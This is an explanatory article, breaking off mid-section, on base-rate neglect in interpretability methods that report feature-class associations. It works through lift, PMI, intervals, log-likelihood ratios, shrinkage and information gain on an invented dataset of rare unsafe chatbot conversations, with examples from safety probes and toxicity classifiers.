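# Base-rate neglect in interpretability methods that report class associations

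## What does it mean to say that a feature is associated with a class?

Base-rate neglect is the mistake of judging how likely something is from the evidence alone, without considering how common that thing is. Medical screening is the standard example. If a disease is rare enough, most people who test positive are healthy, even when the test is good. The same mistake can arise in interpretability, the part of machine-learning research that tries to find out how models arrive at their outputs. Many interpretability methods report that a word, neuron or concept is associated with a class of cases, such as "unsafe". The usefulness of such a claim depends a good deal on how common the class is.

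The classes that matter in AI safety tend to be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, potential to distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

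### The methods and why auditors use them

Word and rule statistics compare how often a word or combination of words occurs inside and outside a class. Saliency maps score how much each part of an input contributes to the model's output; *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the task as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Neuron and concept labels attach a human description to a unit inside a network or to a direction in its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity using many thousands of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at once. The inputs that activate a latent most strongly are used to characterise it (*Interpretation Meets Safety*, 2025). A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a property from a larger model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready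 Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work contributed to the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models.

People who audit safety classifiers, the systems that flag inputs, outputs or model behaviour as unsafe, use these methods because they can't read everything. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 6,144 latents on a model that only sorts news articles into four topics. To choose which latents to examine, they compute the share of the articles activating each latent that belong to a chosen topic, or that the model gets wrong. Ranking latents by topic helps an analyst check that the model has learned sensible concepts, and ranking them by errors can expose a pattern in its mistakes. An auditor of a safety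 classifier wants much the same information. *SAFER* (2025) applies the idea to a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses during training. It selects the latents whose activity differs most between the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt, then has GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety.

### Four counts

Most claims that a feature is associated with a class are based on a table of four numbers. A feature here is anything that can be present or absent in a case, such as a word, an active neuron, an active latent, or a concept.

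| | Unsafe cases | Safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | a | b |
| Feature absent | c | d |

Six quantities come out of it.

- The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of all cases that are unsafe: (a + c) / (a + b + c + d).
- The *hit rate*, or recall, is the share of unsafe cases that have the feature: a / (a + c).
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of safe cases that have it: b / (b + d).
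- *Precision* is the share of cases with the feature that are unsafe: a / (a + b).
- *Lift* is precision divided by the base rate. It tells how many times more common unsafe cases are among those with the feature than overall.
- *Raw frequency* is simply a, with no comparison to safe cases.

Neurons and latents are active to varying degrees, so researchers must decide what counts as "present" before they count anything. Kerrigan and colleagues count a latent as present in an article if at least one token (a word or a piece of one) activates it. This rule is reasonable, but it gives long texts more chances than short ones to contain any given feature.

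All the calculations use one invented data set of 1,000,000 conversations with a chatbot. Of these, 1,000 are unsafe, so the base rate is 0.1%. Four features occur in the data set.

| Feature | Unsafe conversations with it | Safe conversations with it | Hit rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 2% | 0.0005% | 80% |
| B | 600 | 29,970 | 60% | 3% | 2.0% |
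| C | 900 | 499,500 | 90% | 50% | 0.18% |
| D | 0 | 599,400 | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Features A, B and C are all "associated with unsafe conversations", but they differ greatly. Four out of five conversations with A are unsafe, which gives A a lift of 800. However, a feature that almost never occurs can have a very high lift, and A is missing from 980 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations. C has the highest raw frequency, but it also occurs in half of all safe conversations. D never occurs in an unsafe conversation, so its presence is evidence of safety.

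B is the misleading feature. About 98 of every 100 conversations that contain it are safe, even though it looks like a decent detector because it appears in 60% of unsafe conversations and only 3% of safe ones. There are 600 unsafe conversations that contain B. The hit rate of 60% is those 600 divided by the 1,000 unsafe conversations, and the precision of about 2% is the same 600 divided by the 30,570 conversations that contain B.

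### From hit rate to precision

Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to handle in odds. The odds that a case is unsafe are the number of unsafe cases divided by the number of safe ones. Before anyone looks at a feature, the odds in the invented data are 1,000 to 999,000, or 1 to 999. Among the cases with the feature, the odds are a to b. But a is the number of unsafe cases times the hit rate, and b is the number of safe cases times the false-positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives

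**odds after = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate)**

For B, the ratio in brackets is 60 ÷ 3 = 20. Multiplying odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives 20 to 999, and 20 / (20 + 999) is about 2%, the precision in the table. The precision is low even though B multiplies the odds by 20, because the odds were so low to begin with.

Statisticians call the ratio of hit rate to false-positive rate the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) built an explanation method on the weight of evidence in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the method can display the starting odds and the contribution of each piece of evidence as separate bars. In natural logarithms, B adds 3.0 to a starting value of −6.9, which gives −3.9. The paper also gives a rule of thumb from the statistician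 I. J. Good that evidence with a weight above 2 in either direction is worth displaying. B exceeds that threshold if Good's 2 is in natural logarithms, but a conversation containing B is still almost certainly safe.

A ratio around 20 is realistic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports a probe that detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the records of AI agents at work, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of benign records. Dividing 93.1% by 5% gives a ratio of about 19. This is only a rough guide, because the 93.1% refers to chunks and the 5% to whole records. A record contains many chunks, any of which can trigger a flag, so the false-positive rate per chunk is presumably lower and the true ratio higher.

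### Where the base rate gets lost

Base-rate neglect can enter an audit at three points: in the measure, in the data or in the reader's head.

Hit rate, false-positive rate and the ratio between them do not include the base rate. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that fever is twice as common in people with flu as in people without it, but cannot work out from this how common flu is. They add that many interpretability methods never display prior probabilities, their term for base rates. Leaving out the base rate is not a fault in itself. If unsafe conversations become rarer next month but remain the same sort of conversation, B's hit rate and false-positive rate will stay the same, while its precision will have to be recalculated. The mistake is to read "twenty times as common in unsafe conversations" as "probably unsafe".

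The weights given to different errors can also reflect how rare a class is. When Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold for a probe, they weight false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, partly because "true negatives are very rare" (they seem to mean attacks). At a base rate of one in a thousand, there are 999 safe cases for every unsafe one, so an auditor who minded each false alarm as much as each miss would need a weight of 999. At that base rate, a weight of ten treats one miss as about as bad as a hundred false alarms. That may well be the right judgement for cyberattacks, but readers can't infer it from the weight without also knowing the base rate.

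The base rate in a dataset often differs from the one in live traffic. Researchers need enough unsafe examples to train and test on, so they collect unsafe and safe cases in similar numbers. In the preference data behind *SAFER*, every prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected response, a fifty-fifty split by design. If an auditor combines the 1,000 unsafe conversations from the invented example with 1,000 safe ones drawn at random, B appears in 600 of the unsafe conversations and about 30 of the safe ones, so its precision is 95%. That figure is correct for the sample, but it would be a mistake to apply it to live traffic without converting it. The conversion keeps the ratio of 20 and changes the starting odds from 1:1 back to 1:999.

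The conversion assumes that the safe cases in the sample are like the safe cases in traffic, but often they are not. Test sets often include hard negatives, which are safe cases that resemble unsafe ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions that look like attacks. OpenAI also warns that the error rates on its deliberately difficult mental-health tests do not represent average traffic. In such cases the false-positive rate differs between the sample and traffic, so correcting the base rate alone is not enough.

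Even a reader who has the base rate may not use it, as psychologists have found in many experiments, some with physicians. There is also a little evidence from machine learning. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues took ten practitioners through a tutorial on their method. Seven struggled with prior class probabilities, that section took a third of the tutorial time on average, and most participants ignored the priors or used them wrongly. They could still use the tool to answer questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because it displayed class probabilities. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but the result suggests that displaying class probabilities can help readers account for base rates in ways that a definition does not.

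### What the association is for

An auditor who learns that B is associated with unsafe conversations might want to know what unsafe conversations look like, how to find them, or what a classifier responds to when it flags them. A number that is informative for one of these questions can be misleading for another.

Describing a class means reasoning from the class to the feature. Hit rate and false-positive rate are the natural measures for this, and the base rate hardly matters. Detecting a class means reasoning from the feature to the class, which requires knowing the precision, and precision depends on the base rate. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results*, a paper on predicting a person's age from brain connectivity, distinguishes forward models, which express how the data arise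 from underlying factors, from backward models, which predict a variable from the data. It warns that drawing biological conclusions from the raw weights of a backward model can be severely misleading.

A classifier can give a feature a large weight even when the feature is statistically unrelated to the class. Suppose that alarming words accumulate in long conversations, and that length is unrelated to safety. A good classifier will count alarming words and subtract a correction for length. Length then gets a large weight, and someone reading the weights naively would conclude that short conversations are dangerous. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) draws on earlier results to argue that many popular attribution methods can mark suppressors as important, so a high score does not even establish that the feature and the class are statistically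 related.

Success at detection depends on which safe cases are used for comparison. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes that separate broad collections of harmful and harmless requests well. On a set of 70 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic, the unchanged threshold for one Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The probes had presumably learned to recognize dangerous subject matter, which is of little help to a security researcher with a legitimate question about it.

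What the model uses is the hardest of the three to determine from counts. An auditor should first check which class the counts refer to, since "unsafe" may mean the true label or the classifier's verdict, and the rankings of Kerrigan and colleagues can use either. Even if a feature is perfectly associated with the verdict, the classifier may not use it, because the feature may only be correlated with something else that the classifier responds to. Saliency scores have the same problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions that people rarely state.

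Better evidence comes from changing the input and observing the output. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, first used word statistics to find which words go with the "harmful" label in the training data of safety classifiers. To test whether classifiers relied on these words, they then fed classifiers meaningless strings of them. Wrongful rejections generally rose as the strings got longer, which confirmed that they did. *The Illusion of Intent* removed the keywords that signal harm from the prompts given to safety probes. The probes' AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one (0.5 is pure guessing), fell from a perfect 1.0 to below 0.10, so without the keywords the probes ranked most pairs the wrong way round.

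## Why do lift and raw frequency pick out different features?

Before auditors can test what a classifier responds to, they need a shortlist of features to test. They usually get one by computing a number for every feature and sorting by it. In the running example, sorting by lift gives the opposite order from sorting by raw frequency.

| Feature | Raw frequency | Expected by chance | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
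| A | 20 | 0.025 | 800 |
| B | 600 | 30.6 | 19.6 |
| C | 900 | 500.4 | 1.8 |

The reversal comes from the middle column. A feature unrelated to safety would still appear in some unsafe conversations. Its expected count is the number of conversations containing it times the base rate, and lift is the raw frequency divided by that count. C is so common that about 500 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations would contain it even if it were unrelated to safety. Raw frequency doesn't adjust for the expected count, so features that are common everywhere rank highest. With lift, a feature with a tiny expected count needs only a handful of unsafe cases to reach a huge value.

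Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) ran into both problems in *Fightin’ Words*, when they looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. By raw counts, words like "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican, because Republicans had spoken more. Comparing proportions instead of counts helped, but the lists still contained many function words. With odds ratios, which behave much like lift for rare words, obscure words dominated the lists. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby", which seems informative, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for "April" they were 7.4 times.

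A common fix for the first problem is to delete function words. Monroe and colleagues object that this would remove "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion, but keep "Senate", which ranks highly only because senators use it often.

### The ceiling on lift

Precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed one divided by the base rate. In a sample that is half unsafe, the highest possible lift is 2. It is 1,000 at the running example's base rate of 0.1%, and 10,000 at 0.01%, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

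The ceiling makes lifts from different datasets hard to compare. In a balanced sample of the invented conversations, the expected lifts of A, B and C are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.3. A and B look almost equally good in that sample, but in live traffic A's lift is 41 times B's. A lift of 2 means that nearly all conversations with the feature are unsafe in the balanced sample, but only 0.2% of them are in live traffic.

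Lift and precision can move in opposite directions. If unsafe conversations become ten times rarer while every hit rate and false-positive rate stays the same, A's precision falls from 80% to 29%, but its lift rises from 800 to about 2,900. B's lift hardly changes, going from 19.6 to 20.0. As a class gets rarer, lift approaches the likelihood ratio, which is 20 for B and about 4,000 for A. A's lift has more room to rise because the ceiling on lift had kept it well below that ratio.

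### Taking logarithms

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift. In base 2, A has a PMI of 9.6 bits, B 4.3 and C 0.85. The logarithm preserves order, so PMI ranks features exactly as lift does. PMI also has a maximum, which is about 10 bits at a base rate of 0.1%.

The linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed a normalised version in 2009:

**normalised PMI = PMI ÷ −log(share of all cases that have the feature and belong to the class)**

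Normalised PMI runs from −1, when feature and class never occur together, through 0, when they are independent, to 1, when neither occurs without the other. A and "unsafe" occur together in 20 of a million conversations, and the negative logarithm of that share is 15.6 bits. Dividing A's PMI of 9.6 bits by 15.6 gives a score of 0.62. B scores 0.40 and C scores 0.08. Normalising keeps the same order but narrows the gap a great deal, so A's score is only about one and a half times B's. These properties matter beyond word lists because researchers have used PMI to label neurons and normalised PMI to score latents.

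Normalising does not solve the problem of small counts. If a feature occurs in only one conversation, and that conversation happens to be unsafe, its normalised PMI is exactly 0.5, which ranks it above B.

### How luck fills the top of the list

In a hypothetical autoencoder with 65,536 latents, each latent is active in exactly one conversation, chosen at random, so none has anything to do with safety. One conversation in a thousand is unsafe, so about 66 of the latents will be active in an unsafe one. Each of those has a precision of 100% and a lift of 1,000, the maximum, so they all rank above A when latents are sorted by lift.

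Not all real features are that rare, but many are rare enough for this to matter. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) reports that words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of typical English newswire text, and that mutual information computed directly from small counts tends to be too high.

Many analysts respond by ignoring features below some minimum count. Monroe and colleagues argue that this generally removes the worst cases without fixing the problem, because the features that barely meet the minimum then rank highest. Their example is a *Freakonomics* ranking of baby names by the mother's education, which included only names used at least ten times. They suspect that most of the top names, such as Lucienne and Dov, had barely more than ten uses.

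If each of the 65,536 irrelevant latents is active in ten random conversations, about 650 will be active in at least one unsafe conversation and get a lift of 100 or more, five times B's. A minimum on the number of unsafe cases works better, because the chance that any of these latents would be active in three unsafe conversations is below 1%. But such a minimum also hides any kind of harm with fewer examples than the cut-off.

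### Intervals

A gentler approach is to keep every feature and report how uncertain its precision is. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions from small samples. If n conversations have the feature and a share p of them are unsafe, its limits are

**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For A, n is 25 and p is 0.8, which gives a precision between 61% and 91%. Dividing by the base rate turns this into a lift between about 610 and 910. So A is a strong feature even at the pessimistic end.

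For a feature seen once, in an unsafe conversation, the interval runs from 21% to 100%. The interval is suitably wide, but its lower limit still corresponds to a lift of 207, far above B's 19.6. An auditor who sorted by the lower limit would rank A first, followed by 66 features that are associated with unsafe conversations only by chance.

The interval formula doesn't include the base rate. For roughly 65,470 of the 65,536 irrelevant latents, those that fired in a safe conversation, the interval runs from 0% to 79% and contains the true value of 0.1%. The interval is wrong only for the other 66, but sorting puts those in front of the auditor. Concluding from such a list that a latent has "at least 21% precision" is therefore base-rate neglect.

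### The log-likelihood ratio

Dunning's remedy is to rank features by how badly the data fit the assumption that feature and class are unrelated. Let k₁ be the number of unsafe conversations among the n₁ that have the feature, and k₂ the number among the n₂ that lack it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two shares, and p the base rate. The score is

**2 × [log L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + log L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − log L(p, k₁, n₁) − log L(p, k₂, n₂)]**

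where log L(p, k, n) = k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), in natural logarithms. The score for A is 252. For the feature seen once it is 14, roughly twice the logarithm of 1,000.

Dunning compared this score with Pearson's chi-squared, a more familiar test of association, on 31,777 words of text from a Swiss bank. The task was to find pairs of words that occur next to each other more often than chance would predict. Seventeen of the 18 pairs tied at the top of the chi-squared list, including "wood pulp" and "window frames", occurred only once. The log-likelihood list began with "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water". Chi-squared relies on an approximation that needs reasonably large counts, and only 11 of the 2,693 pairs, all containing the word "the", met that condition.

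The same happens in the running example, where chi-squared ranks the feature seen once (999) above C (639), but the log-likelihood ratio ranks C (735) above the feature seen once (14).

A score of 14 is still well above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, so all 66 accidents would pass. Dividing the 5% by the number of features tested raises the threshold to about 24, which excludes the accidents and keeps A.

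The score has two drawbacks for an auditor. It has no sign, so D, which never occurs in an unsafe conversation, scores 1,831 and ranks second after B. It also measures how much evidence there is for an association, not how strong the association is. With a million conversations, even C's weak association is beyond doubt, so C ranks above A.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls an estimate based on few cases towards a typical value. Monroe and colleagues do this by adding imaginary data before they compare the parties, a method called the log-odds ratio with an informative Dirichlet prior. The imaginary data contain each word as often as ordinary speech does, so they pull the estimate for every word towards equal use by the parties.

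The method carries over from words to conversations. Add m imaginary conversations to the unsafe class and m to the safe class, and let q be the share of all real conversations that have the feature. With a, b, c and d as in the table of four counts, the difference in log-odds is

**δ = log[(a + mq) / (c + m(1 − q))] − log[(b + mq) / (d + m(1 − q))]**

The variance of δ is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four quantities in round brackets. The final score is δ divided by the square root of this variance.

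With m set to 1,000, feature A has a δ of 7.6 and a score of 15. The feature seen once has a larger δ, 13.1, but its variance is about 1,000, so its score is only 0.4. In the Senate speeches, this prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and added "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary".

The auditor has to choose m, and when one class is rare, the choice affects that class much more. A thousand imaginary conversations make up half of the data for the unsafe class but only a thousandth for the safe class. This errs on the cautious side, but a value of m borrowed from a balanced problem may shrink real differences.

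Drug-safety agencies shrink lift itself. Their databases hold reports that a patient took a drug and suffered an adverse event, and analysts look for drug-event pairs that occur together unexpectedly often. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), by the statistician William DuMouchel, applied this approach to 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. That makes 1.3 million possible pairs, and most cells in such tables hold a count of 0 or 1. The method starts with lift, which is the observed count divided by the expected count.

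A simplified version of the correction adds the same constant k to both counts:

**shrunken lift = (observed + k) ÷ (expected + k)**

With k = 1, A falls from 800 to 21 ÷ 1.025 = 20.5, and the feature seen once falls from 1,000 to 2.0. B barely moves, from 19.6 to 19.0, because its counts are large enough to outweigh k. DuMouchel's model describes the true ratios in the whole table with a mixture of two gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. It estimates their shape from the data instead of using a k set by hand. Each pair's score is the geometric mean of the ratios that remain plausible given its count. If the data contain some very large true ratios, the fitted mixture can leave a feature like A much higher than 20.5.

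*Data Mining at FDA*, by Duggirala, Tonning and colleagues, shows how strong the effect is in practice. With a single report, a ratio of 10,000 shrinks to a score close to 1. In the paper's plot, a pair needs a ratio of about 10,000 to score above 5 if it has two reports, about 100 if it has ten, and about 10 if it has 20. By that standard, A, with 20 cases and a ratio of 800, would be a clear signal.

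| Measure | A | B | C | Seen once, in an unsafe conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 800 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 1,000 |
| Normalised PMI | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Lower Wilson limit, as lift | 609 | 18 | 1.7 | 207 |
| Log-likelihood ratio | 252 | 2,875 | 735 | 14 |
| Log-odds score, m = 1,000 | 15 | 56 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Shrunken lift, k = 1 | 20.5 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Shrunken lift seems the best compromise for a shortlist. It keeps A and B at the top, still measures strength of association, and puts accidental associations near the bottom. But none of the corrections helps if the cases aren't independent. If one user pasted the same prompt into 20 conversations, A is supported by only one independent case, and every formula above will overstate the evidence for it.

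### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

A well-known failure of a safety classifier arose from words that had high lift in its training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a model that detects toxic comments, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and counted how often identity terms such as "gay" occurred in the training data. The lifts below are calculated from the rounded frequencies they reported.

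| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 2 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |

Raw frequency would rank "white" and "black" above "queer", while lift ranks them well below it. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training data had the same base rate, lift could not exceed about 10, and a lift of 6 means about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. On a site where 1% of comments are toxic, the same hit rate and false-positive rate would give the word a precision of about 11%.

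The apparent doubling for "transgender" could be chance because the counts are small. At that base rate, its figures correspond to roughly 5 toxic comments out of 26, and the Wilson interval for its precision, about 9% to 38%, includes the base rate.

Dixon and colleagues attribute the classifier's mistake to the combination of these skewed frequencies, the size of the dataset and the way they trained the model. The dataset had too few harmless uses of the words for the model to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones. To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic, until examples containing each affected term were toxic about as often as examples in the dataset as a whole. This brought the lift of those terms down to about 1. They balanced comments of different lengths separately, because toxic comments tend to be shorter.

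To test the result, they put identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic, and measured how far the classifier's false-positive rate for each term differed from its overall rate. The total deviation fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not reduce it, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed, with AUROC going from 0.960 to 0.959. Considerable differences between terms remained.

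Later work found problems that a list of words could not show. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) compared the whole distribution of a classifier's scores across groups instead of its errors at one threshold. Their new test set contains nearly 2 million real comments, 450,000 of them annotated for the identities they mention. Using these measures, they found new and potentially subtle biases in public models. Some toxicity detectors also flag friendly greetings that contain markers of African American English.

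### When a high lift is useful

An auditor looking for a rare but distinct kind of harm wants features with high lift. The "unsafe" class usually mixes very different harms, so a feature missing from 98% of unsafe conversations may still be present in nearly every case of one particular abuse. An auditor who ranked features by raw frequency would never notice A. Checking A also takes little reading, because only 25 conversations contain it and 20 of those are unsafe. Finding 20 unsafe conversations through B would require reading about 1,000.

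Drug-safety reviewers use their shrunken ratios to flag drug reactions that need a closer look. For over 60 years, doctors had treated propylthiouracil and methimazole as interchangeable for children with Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. Duggirala and colleagues report that the ratios for severe liver injury were high for propylthiouracil but not for methimazole. They also stress that such a signal cannot establish a cause by itself, and that people have to read the case reports.

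High lift misleads when the auditor wants a detector for the whole class. A filter built on A would raise few false alarms but miss nearly all unsafe conversations. High lift also misleads when the association comes from how people collected or produced the data, as with the identity terms. No interval or prior would have removed "gay" from the top of that list, since the word appeared in hundreds of toxic comments and its association with the label was real. To catch the problem, an auditor would have had to look at the harmless comments containing the word.

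## What does information gain measure when one class is rare?

Information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty about the class from learning whether a feature is present. Lift and raw frequency describe only the conversations that contain the feature, while information gain also includes the information from its absence. Decision trees, which classify by checking one feature after another, often use information gain to choose which feature to check next.

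Uncertainty here means entropy, which has the bit as its unit. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, the entropy of the class is

**H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when half the cases are unsafe. It is close to zero when unsafe cases are rare, because someone who guesses "safe" every time will almost always be right. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, it is 0.0114 bits. Information gain is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains once the feature is known:

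**information gain = H(base rate) − [share with feature × H(precision) + share without feature × H(share unsafe among those without it)]**

The 30,570 conversations with feature B are 2.0% unsafe and have an entropy of 0.139 bits. The 969,430 without it are 0.04% unsafe and have an entropy of 0.0052 bits. The weighted average is 0.0093 bits, so the gain is 0.0021 bits. Finding B in a conversation increases uncertainty from 0.011 to 0.139 bits, because "safe" becomes a less reliable guess. The average falls only because uncertainty decreases for the 97% of conversations without B.

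| Feature | Information gain, 0.1% unsafe | Share of the maximum | Information gain, 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00018 bits | 1.6% | 0.010 bits |
| B | 0.0021 bits | 18% | 0.32 bits |
| C | 0.00053 bits | 4.6% | 0.15 bits |
| D | 0.0013 bits | 12% | 0.40 bits |

The features are in the same order in the first column as under the log-likelihood ratio, because Dunning's score is information gain multiplied by 2 × ln 2 × the number of cases, a factor of about 1.39 million here. The two measures always rank features identically within a dataset, but information gain does not grow as data accumulate. It therefore measures strength, though not in the same way as lift. A feature seen once, in an unsafe conversation, has the maximum lift of 1,000 but a gain of only 0.00001 bits.

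### The ceiling

The remaining uncertainty cannot be negative, so information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the class. A perfect detector reaches this maximum, which is 1 bit for balanced classes, 0.081 bits at a base rate of 1%, 0.0114 at 0.1% and 0.0015 at 0.01%.

Raw information gain is therefore not comparable between classes of different rarity. A perfect detector for a harm that occurs in 0.01% of conversations has an information gain of 0.0015 bits. B has a gain of 0.0021 bits about its own, more common class, even though 98% of its alarms are false. An auditor who sorted both by information gain would rank B higher.

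Zheng, Wu and Srihari (2004), in *Feature Selection for Text Categorization on Imbalanced Data*, calculated the information gain of words for 58 categories of Reuters news articles, each making up between 0.1% and 7% of the training set. The best word scored 0.057 for the most common category and 0.004 for the rarest, about a fourteenfold drop. The maximum possible score falls even more over the same range, about thirtyfold, so the best word for the rarest category provided a larger share of the possible information about category membership.

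Dividing each gain by the class's entropy, as in the table's third column, makes such comparisons fairer but does not change how features rank within a class.

### Features that mark safe cases

Like the log-likelihood ratio, information gain has no sign. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005) call entropy a class-neutral version of precision in *ROC 'n' Rule Learning*, a study of measures for choosing classification rules. A group of conversations that is 2% unsafe has the same entropy as one that is 98% unsafe. So D, the marker of safe conversations, outranks both A and C on a list meant to show what is associated with "unsafe".

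D deserves a high score because it lets an auditor set aside 599,400 conversations without losing any of the 1,000 unsafe ones. But it would be a mistake to give a colleague or a language model the top-ranked features under the heading "features of unsafe conversations".

The simplest remedy is to restore the sign. Zheng and colleagues multiply information gain by −1 whenever the feature is less common inside the class than outside it, which means ad < bc in the table of four counts. D then ranks last, at −0.0013 bits. Another option is the version of information gain used in FOIL, a rule-learning program, which Fürnkranz and Flach describe as counting only the cases that a rule selects. For a single-feature rule, this equals raw frequency times the logarithm of lift. B scores 2,577, C 762, A 193 and D zero.

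D is also a stronger marker of safety than an auditor should expect to find. Safe conversations cover almost every subject, so few features will be common among them and absent from unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues make this argument about news articles, and their data support it. In all 58 categories, the best word for membership had a higher information gain than the best word against it. It was less than three times as high in the most common category and ten times as high in the rarest. They also selected 50 words per category with chi-squared, which ignores the sign too. Every selected word pointed towards membership in 56 categories, and all but one did in each of the other two. Ignoring the sign may therefore do little harm to a short list for a rare class, but it matters more as the list gets longer or the classes get closer in size.

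Deleting the negative features does not always help either, because classifiers can use them. With 50 words per category, a naive Bayes classifier had an F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate) of 0.69 when Zheng and colleagues chose words by ordinary information gain, and 0.67 when they used the signed version, which favours positive words. They then used a signed form of chi-squared to choose positive and negative words separately, and tuned the proportion for each category on the training data. This raised the naive Bayes score from 0.67 to 0.74. Logistic regression's score rose from 0.74 to 0.76, still below its 0.77 with the whole vocabulary.

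For an audit, it seems better to list the features that suggest danger separately from those that suggest safety. In a mixed list, one kind could leave no room for the other.

### How the ranking depends on the mix

If an auditor builds a balanced sample from the running example, D overtakes B in information gain, with 0.40 bits against 0.32, even though neither feature's hit rate or false-positive rate has changed. The order flips when unsafe conversations make up about 28% of the sample.

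For a rare class, there is a useful approximation. With h for the hit rate and f for the false-positive rate,

**information gain ≈ base rate × [h log₂(h/f) + (1 − h) log₂((1 − h)/(1 − f))]**

The expression in square brackets is the average weight of evidence, in bits, that the feature supplies across the unsafe cases. B supplies 4.3 bits in the 60% of unsafe conversations that contain it. In the other 40%, its absence supplies 1.3 bits of evidence against the conversation being unsafe. The average is 2.1 bits, and multiplying by 0.001 gives the 0.0021 in the table.

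This also explains why A scores so low. Its presence provides 12 bits, but only one unsafe conversation in 50 contains it, so the average over unsafe conversations is about 0.2. D's absence provides only 1.3 bits, but every unsafe conversation lacks D, so the average is also 1.3. Information gain favors features that give a little information about many unsafe cases over those that give a lot about a few, so an auditor looking for a rare, distinct kind of abuse should not rely on it.

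The expression in square brackets does not contain the base rate, so once the class is rare, making it ten times rarer divides the gains by about ten and does not change the order of these four features. The ranking is unstable mainly between rare and balanced data, and unfortunately researchers make that change when they build a balanced dataset.

Flach's *The Geometry of ROC Space* gives a general way to see which measures behave like this. It plots each feature as a point, with its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its hit rate on the vertical axis. For any measure, one can draw contours through the points that have equal scores. Changing the base rate may move the contours, but it does not move the points.

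For precision, the contours are straight lines through the origin. Changing the base rate changes the value of each line but not its position, so the order of the features stays the same. Flach calls such a measure weakly skew-insensitive. A strongly skew-insensitive measure keeps both its contours and its values when the base rate changes.

Information gain has neither property. In *Learning Decision Trees for Unbalanced Data*, Cieslak and Chawla plotted its contours for classes of equal size and for a class ratio of 1 to 10, and found that the contours flatten as the imbalance grows. This change in shape can reverse the ranking of two features, as it does for B and D.

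### Measures that leave out the base rate

A measure computed only from hit rate and false-positive rate is strongly skew-insensitive. The simplest is the difference between the two rates. The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in an unsafe case by the odds of finding it in a safe one:

**odds ratio = [h ÷ (1 − h)] ÷ [f ÷ (1 − f)]**

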